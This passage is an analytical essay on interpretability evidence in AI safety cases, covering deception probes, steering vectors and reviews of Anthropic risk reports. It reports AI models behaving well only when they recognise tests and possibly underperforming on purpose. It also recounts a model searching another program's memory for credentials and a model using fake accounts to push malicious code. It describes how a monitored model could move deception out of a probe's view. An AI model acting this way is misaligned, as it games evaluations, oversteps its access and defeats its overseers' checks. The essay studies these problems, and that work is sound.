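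They recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned one, and not treating a learned effect as evidence that the network uses a location where the whole state has no effect. This is a sensible default, but a learned effect that exceeds the whole-state effect can also be genuine, because a state may hold two real variables with opposing effects. The comparison is also less useful when the task is to change one thing and preserve others. In the option-position tasks, for example, copying the whole state can carry over the donor's label as well as its position.

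Because IIA is an average, a score of 90 percent could mean that every realizer works 90 percent of the time, or that 10 percent of realizers never work and the rest always do.

### A test plan for one variable

Suppose a team proposes that a few directions in one layer hold a variable with two values, "go along with the user" and "don't", and that setting it to "don't" keeps false agreement at or below 15 percent, whatever method is used. If this is true, the rates of false agreement under any two realizers of "don't" (activation patterns that count as that value) can differ by at most 15 percentage points. The claim therefore includes a tolerance for differences between realizers.

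1. **Fix the design.** The team chooses the layer and directions on a development set. It then writes down the prompts, edits and pass mark before looking at any test results.
2. **Vary the realizer.** It collects internal states from ten kinds of conversation in which the model corrected a user, such as polite ones, hostile ones and ones about history.
3. **Vary the edit method.** For each kind, it first copies the chosen directions from a real conversation. Separately, it adds a difference-in-means vector v computed from that kind alone, with the strength α = (target − h · v) / (v · v) recalculated on each prompt so that the reading reaches the same target.
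4. **Vary the inputs.** It uses questions about arithmetic, common misconceptions and medicine, and leaves medicine out of the development set.
5. **Run controls.** It repeats the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights, scoring which of two answers the copy prefers, since untrained models can also reach a high IIA. It also tests random directions and copies the whole state at the same layer. A follow-up question that depends on the first answer checks whether the model uses the edited value.

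Ten realizers, two methods and three subjects make 60 combinations. If the team divides a 5 percent error allowance among these and uses a one-sided version of the fixed-sample bound, it needs about 1,420 questions per subject. A combination passes if its observed rate of false agreement is 10 percent or less. The team can reuse each subject's questions for every realizer and method, so it needs about 4,260 questions and 85,000 edited runs in total, plus the controls.

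Here are some invented results, with the average rate of false agreement over the ten realizers and the rate for the worst one.

| Subject | Copied states: average | Copied states: worst | Added vectors: average | Added vectors: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Misconceptions | 6% | 9% | 8% | 31% |
| Medicine | 7% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

All six averages are below 10 percent, but the claim fails because one vector leaves false agreement at 31 percent on misconceptions. If the controls show much weaker effects, the team still has good evidence for a narrower claim about copied states from these ten kinds of conversation. The team might also keep the vector method and exclude the vector that failed, but it would then have to test the revised claim on new questions, because it would have chosen the exclusion after seeing the results.

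## What a safety case can rest on a grouped variable

A vector that fails on one subject is a minor setback in a research project, but it matters more if a developer has cited it as a reason to think a model is safe to release.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Some countries have long required them for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. The writer divides one broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest step. AI developers have only recently tried this. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated as "very low, but not fully negligible" the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's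 Pilot Sabotage Risk* calls this the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. Claim 3 is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many contexts is "very unlikely". Four kinds of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce a bad model, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of how the models behave. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

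Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they wouldn't all fail together. A model that can tell when someone is testing it would weaken at least two of the four. It could behave well during the alignment assessment just because it recognizes the test, and part of the good record of earlier models also comes from tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

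Interpretability findings can help with narrow claims of this sort. How much evidence is needed depends on whether the developer wants to detect a behavior, prevent it, or rule it out.

### Monitors

A monitor reads a quantity from the model's activations, such as the output of a deception probe, and raises an alarm when it is high. For monitoring, the probe only has to predict deception, but it has to do so well on real traffic, where lies may be rare.

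Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies include 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches 95 of them and also flags about 10,000 honest replies, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Whether that is good enough depends on how the flagged replies are handled. It may be practical to run a second, more resource-intensive check on them, but blocking them all may not be acceptable.

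This calculation doesn't require the probe's direction to cause anything, just as a barometer can be a good storm monitor without causing storms. Causal questions matter when conditions change. Suppose that every lie in the probe's training data came from a conversation in which someone had told the model to lie. The probe may have learned to detect the instruction. If so, it will do very well on similar conversations but may miss a lie that the model tells unprompted. To tell whether the probe detects lying or the instruction to lie, the team needs cases where only one of the two is present, such as unprompted lies and instructions that the model ignored.

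If the team has also shown that the lying depends on the state the probe measures, it has more reason to expect the probe to work in new conditions. But the probe would still miss a lie produced by a mechanism that doesn't involve that state.

Training pressure is the harder problem. If a developer penalizes the model for high probe readings, training favors any change that lowers them. The model might become honest, or it might represent deception along a different direction, much as happened when researchers penalized movement along a trait direction during fine-tuning. Showing beforehand that the direction was causal doesn't prevent this, because the training changes the weights that made it causal. The developer can keep the probe out of training or test it again afterward on fresh examples of known deception. A developer who discards every version of a model that sets off the alarm also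 selects for low readings, even without intending to.

### Preventing a behavior

"Suppressing this variable prevents that behavior" is a much stronger claim, and it requires a determinate effect, meaning that every way of suppressing the variable that the safety case allows must bring the behavior below the stated limit. Showing that the variable predicts the behavior well is not enough to support this claim.

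A finding about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how this can go wrong even with fixed directions. In *Split Personality*, the blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) describes a passage in Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's abilities and risks. Sparse autoencoder features labeled "security risks" and "policy violations" were active while the model was searching another program's memory for login credentials, but it continued anyway. According to bigsnarfdude, Anthropic says such features have a "dual role", in which low activation makes a transgression more likely by introducing the idea and high activation has a different effect.

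These features look promising for a monitor, since they were active at the right moment, but they are awkward to use as a control. If high activation keeps the model from transgressing, then turning the features down from high to low could make a transgression more likely, while turning them down from low to zero could make it less likely. "Reduce the feature" would then be an ambiguous manipulation, even though it changes only one quantity. A safety case would have to specify the level the edit sets and include tests of that level from different starting points.

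### Ruling a trait out

The most demanding claim is that a model lacks a trait, such as a tendency to sabotage its developer's work. A safety case that makes this claim has to cover every important realizer of the trait, including those nobody has thought of. If a developer looks for five internal patterns that could produce sabotage and finds none, the model could still have a sixth that the developer didn't look for.

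Joshi and colleagues use an analogy with two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Someone who looked at the filings, weighed them and picked them up would find no difference without a magnet. A model could likewise have a trait that none of the available tests would reveal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly raised the possibility in its review of the 2025 pilot report that the evaluations might miss "instinctual" misaligned reasoning.

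Comparing the results of two searches that work differently gives some idea of how much they missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. Suppose one method finds 12 distinct ways in which a model misbehaves, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. If the methods are independent and every way is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is missing. If only 2 were on both lists, the estimate would be 60 and the lists would contain 20, so about 40 would be missing. These assumptions are generous. The worst behaviors may be hard for any method to find, so the true number could well be higher.

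Real reviews provide similar evidence, but without the numbers. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted some low-severity misbehavior that the alignment assessment hadn't caught. METR took this, and the risk that the model had recognized the tests, as a sign that similar behaviors might remain undetected.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

In one evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had realized they were being tested. Anyone making a safety case needs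 to know which explanation is right, because only the first gives a reason to expect good behavior in ordinary use.

Models can recognize when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions Claude 3 Opus remarking on an out-of-place sentence while searching a long text, and the paper's own linear probes could detect this kind of awareness from activations. Developers can respond by making their tests more realistic, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists a realism filter among its methods. Anthropic's researchers also tried to remove the model's awareness of being tested.

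*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic suppressed representations of test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic found that the model had become more aware of tests late in its training, and that autoencoder features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", had become active more often. It then steered the model in two ways, along these features and along directions computed from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. Steering made the model less likely to say that it was being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic did the same kind of suppression for Mythos Preview, this time also checking the activations for test awareness that the model didn't express.

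Suppose a steered model still behaves well, and a developer concludes that it would also behave well in deployment. That conclusion depends on at least five premises.

1. The edit removes the model's belief that it is in a test, and not just its habit of saying so.
2. It removes every form of that belief that affects behavior.
3. It leaves the other causes of the behavior alone, such as the model's competence and its concern about harm.
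4. A model that is unaware because of an edit behaves like one that is unaware because nobody is testing it.
5. The test scenarios offer the same temptations as real use.

An ambiguous manipulation would break the second premise, and usually the fourth. "Aware of being tested" could cover several internal states. A model might register that a scenario looks invented or that someone will check its work, and either can occur without the other. A novelist's request involves an invented scenario without any test, and an accountant's real work gets checked.

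A toy example with made-up numbers has two features, "invented" and "checked". In 40 percent of conversations with "invented" on, the model says it is being tested, compared with 5 percent with it off. It takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 percent of conversations with "checked" on and 20 percent with it off. Both features are on in tests and off in deployment.

| Edit during the test | Says it is being tested | Takes the shortcut |
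|---|---|---|
| none | 40% | 2% |
| switch off "invented" | 5% | 2% |
| switch off "checked" | 40% | 20% |
| switch off both | 5% | 20% |

When a team switches off "invented", the model nearly stops talking about tests and still behaves well, as the team hoped. But in deployment the model will take the shortcut ten times as often as in the team's test. This worry is plausible because the pair of sentences about fictional and real scenarios seems closer to "invented" than to "checked".

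If the steered model behaves worse, the result is also ambiguous. The model may have been behaving well because it recognized the test, or the edit may have been fat-handed and broken the third premise. For example, steering against an "AI safety" feature could reduce the model's reasoning about safety as well as about tests, and the model would then misbehave more than it would in real use.

According to gentic.news, a team at AISI replicated the steering method from the Opus 4.6 system card, using Anthropic's contrasting sentences, and also tried many control vectors. If control vectors unrelated to tests change behavior as much as the targeted ones, the change is no evidence about test awareness. If only the targeted vectors change behavior, the team can set aside the explanation that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but it still has to separate test awareness from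 other things the targeted sentences share.

Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering then made the model write code in evaluations as it did in deployment. They had computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so they couldn't have fitted it to the behavior. This is good evidence that the fourth premise can hold. But the researchers had trained in the dependence on tests themselves, and type hints are harmless. A model that behaves well in tests for reasons that researchers did not train into it might rely on other cues, and they would have no known deployment behavior to compare with the steered behavior.

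### What different edits would add

The toy team could expose its mistake by repeating the suppression with different edits, whereas using more prompts would only make it surer of its 2 percent. If one of those edits switched off "checked", the rate would jump to 20 percent, and the team would know that "test awareness" isn't one variable for this outcome. The edits have to differ in the right respect, because ten vectors computed from ten pairs of sentences about fiction might all miss "checked".

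It would help to copy in activations from real deployment conversations, with users' permission, because they capture whatever form the model's lack of test awareness normally takes. The team could also reverse the experiment by adding test awareness to ordinary conversations and measuring whether behavior improves. In the toy model, switching on "checked" in deployment would lower the rate from 20 percent to 2 percent, while switching on "invented" would not change it. The reversed experiment starts from the natural state the safety case is about, so it depends less on the fourth premise.

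If all these edits have the same effect on behavior, the safety case has evidence of a determinate effect over the realizers tested. Steering vectors aren't unique, so this result wouldn't show that the team had found the model's own representation of being tested. The safety case doesn't need to show that, because the developer claims that behavior doesn't depend on awareness of tests, and a model could know it is in a test and act no differently.

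The newest figures on test awareness come from the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge then scored it for awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of transcripts, against 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes behavior, or in which direction.

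The complaint seems right to me­thodologists' eyes and to a safety reviewer's, because the score can't supply that estimate.

The judge draws a causal conclusion, that awareness shaped a choice, mostly from observing readouts. Suppose that 430 of 1,000 transcripts have high scores and that the model misbehaves in 10, all among the other 570. The overall rate of misbehavior is 1 percent. If the model without awareness would have misbehaved as often in the 430 as in the rest, its rate would be about 1.8 percent. But the scenarios it recognized as tests may also have been the ones most likely to elicit misbehavior, and the counts are consistent with a rate as high as 44 percent. Rerunning those 430 scenarios with awareness suppressed by several different edits would narrow the range a great deal.

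### METR's review of the August report

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) points out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and their best guess was that Anthropic was right.

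They accepted it mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

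The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change.

The verdict rests on the models' limited capability, so interpretability evidence about their motives can't have contributed much to it. In effect, the reviewers agreed with the top-level claim but doubted the branch of the argument that such evidence would support. If capabilities keep growing, the developer will need that branch to support the claim. The capability argument also depends partly on test awareness, since a model that recognizes a test could underperform on purpose. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that the models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

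### Working within tested limits

One could object that this asks too much, since engineers routinely rely on imperfect aggregates. The total weight of a truck is an ambiguous variable for a short bridge, because forty tonnes on closely spaced axles strain the bridge more than forty tonnes spread out. Weight limits are still useful. Regulators in the United States limit the weight on a group of axles according to the distance between them, which handles the realizers that matter, and leave the rest to safety margins.

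Interpretability has its own version of this view. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability want researchers to work toward measurable goals without insisting on a full understanding of the model. Joshi and colleagues, who want stricter causal standards, concede that there are impressive successes: concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play, and steering vectors can make models refuse requests. METR reasoned similarly in March, when it said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

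The objection is sound as long as use stays within the tested range or someone notices when it doesn't, failures are small enough to learn from, and nothing is searching for the exceptions. Bridges mostly meet these conditions, since nobody chooses the loads on a bridge to find its weakest point.

A steering vector that makes a customer service model less sycophantic can meet these conditions too. If it fails on some kinds of question, users complain and the company adjusts it. A deception monitor can meet them if it is one of several checks and isn't used in training. The claim that a model would never sabotage its developer is much harder to defend this way, because the first failure might be catastrophic, and both further training and the model's ability to recognize tests could steer its behavior toward cases the tests don't cover. Success within the tested limits is therefore evidence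 for that claim only within those limits.
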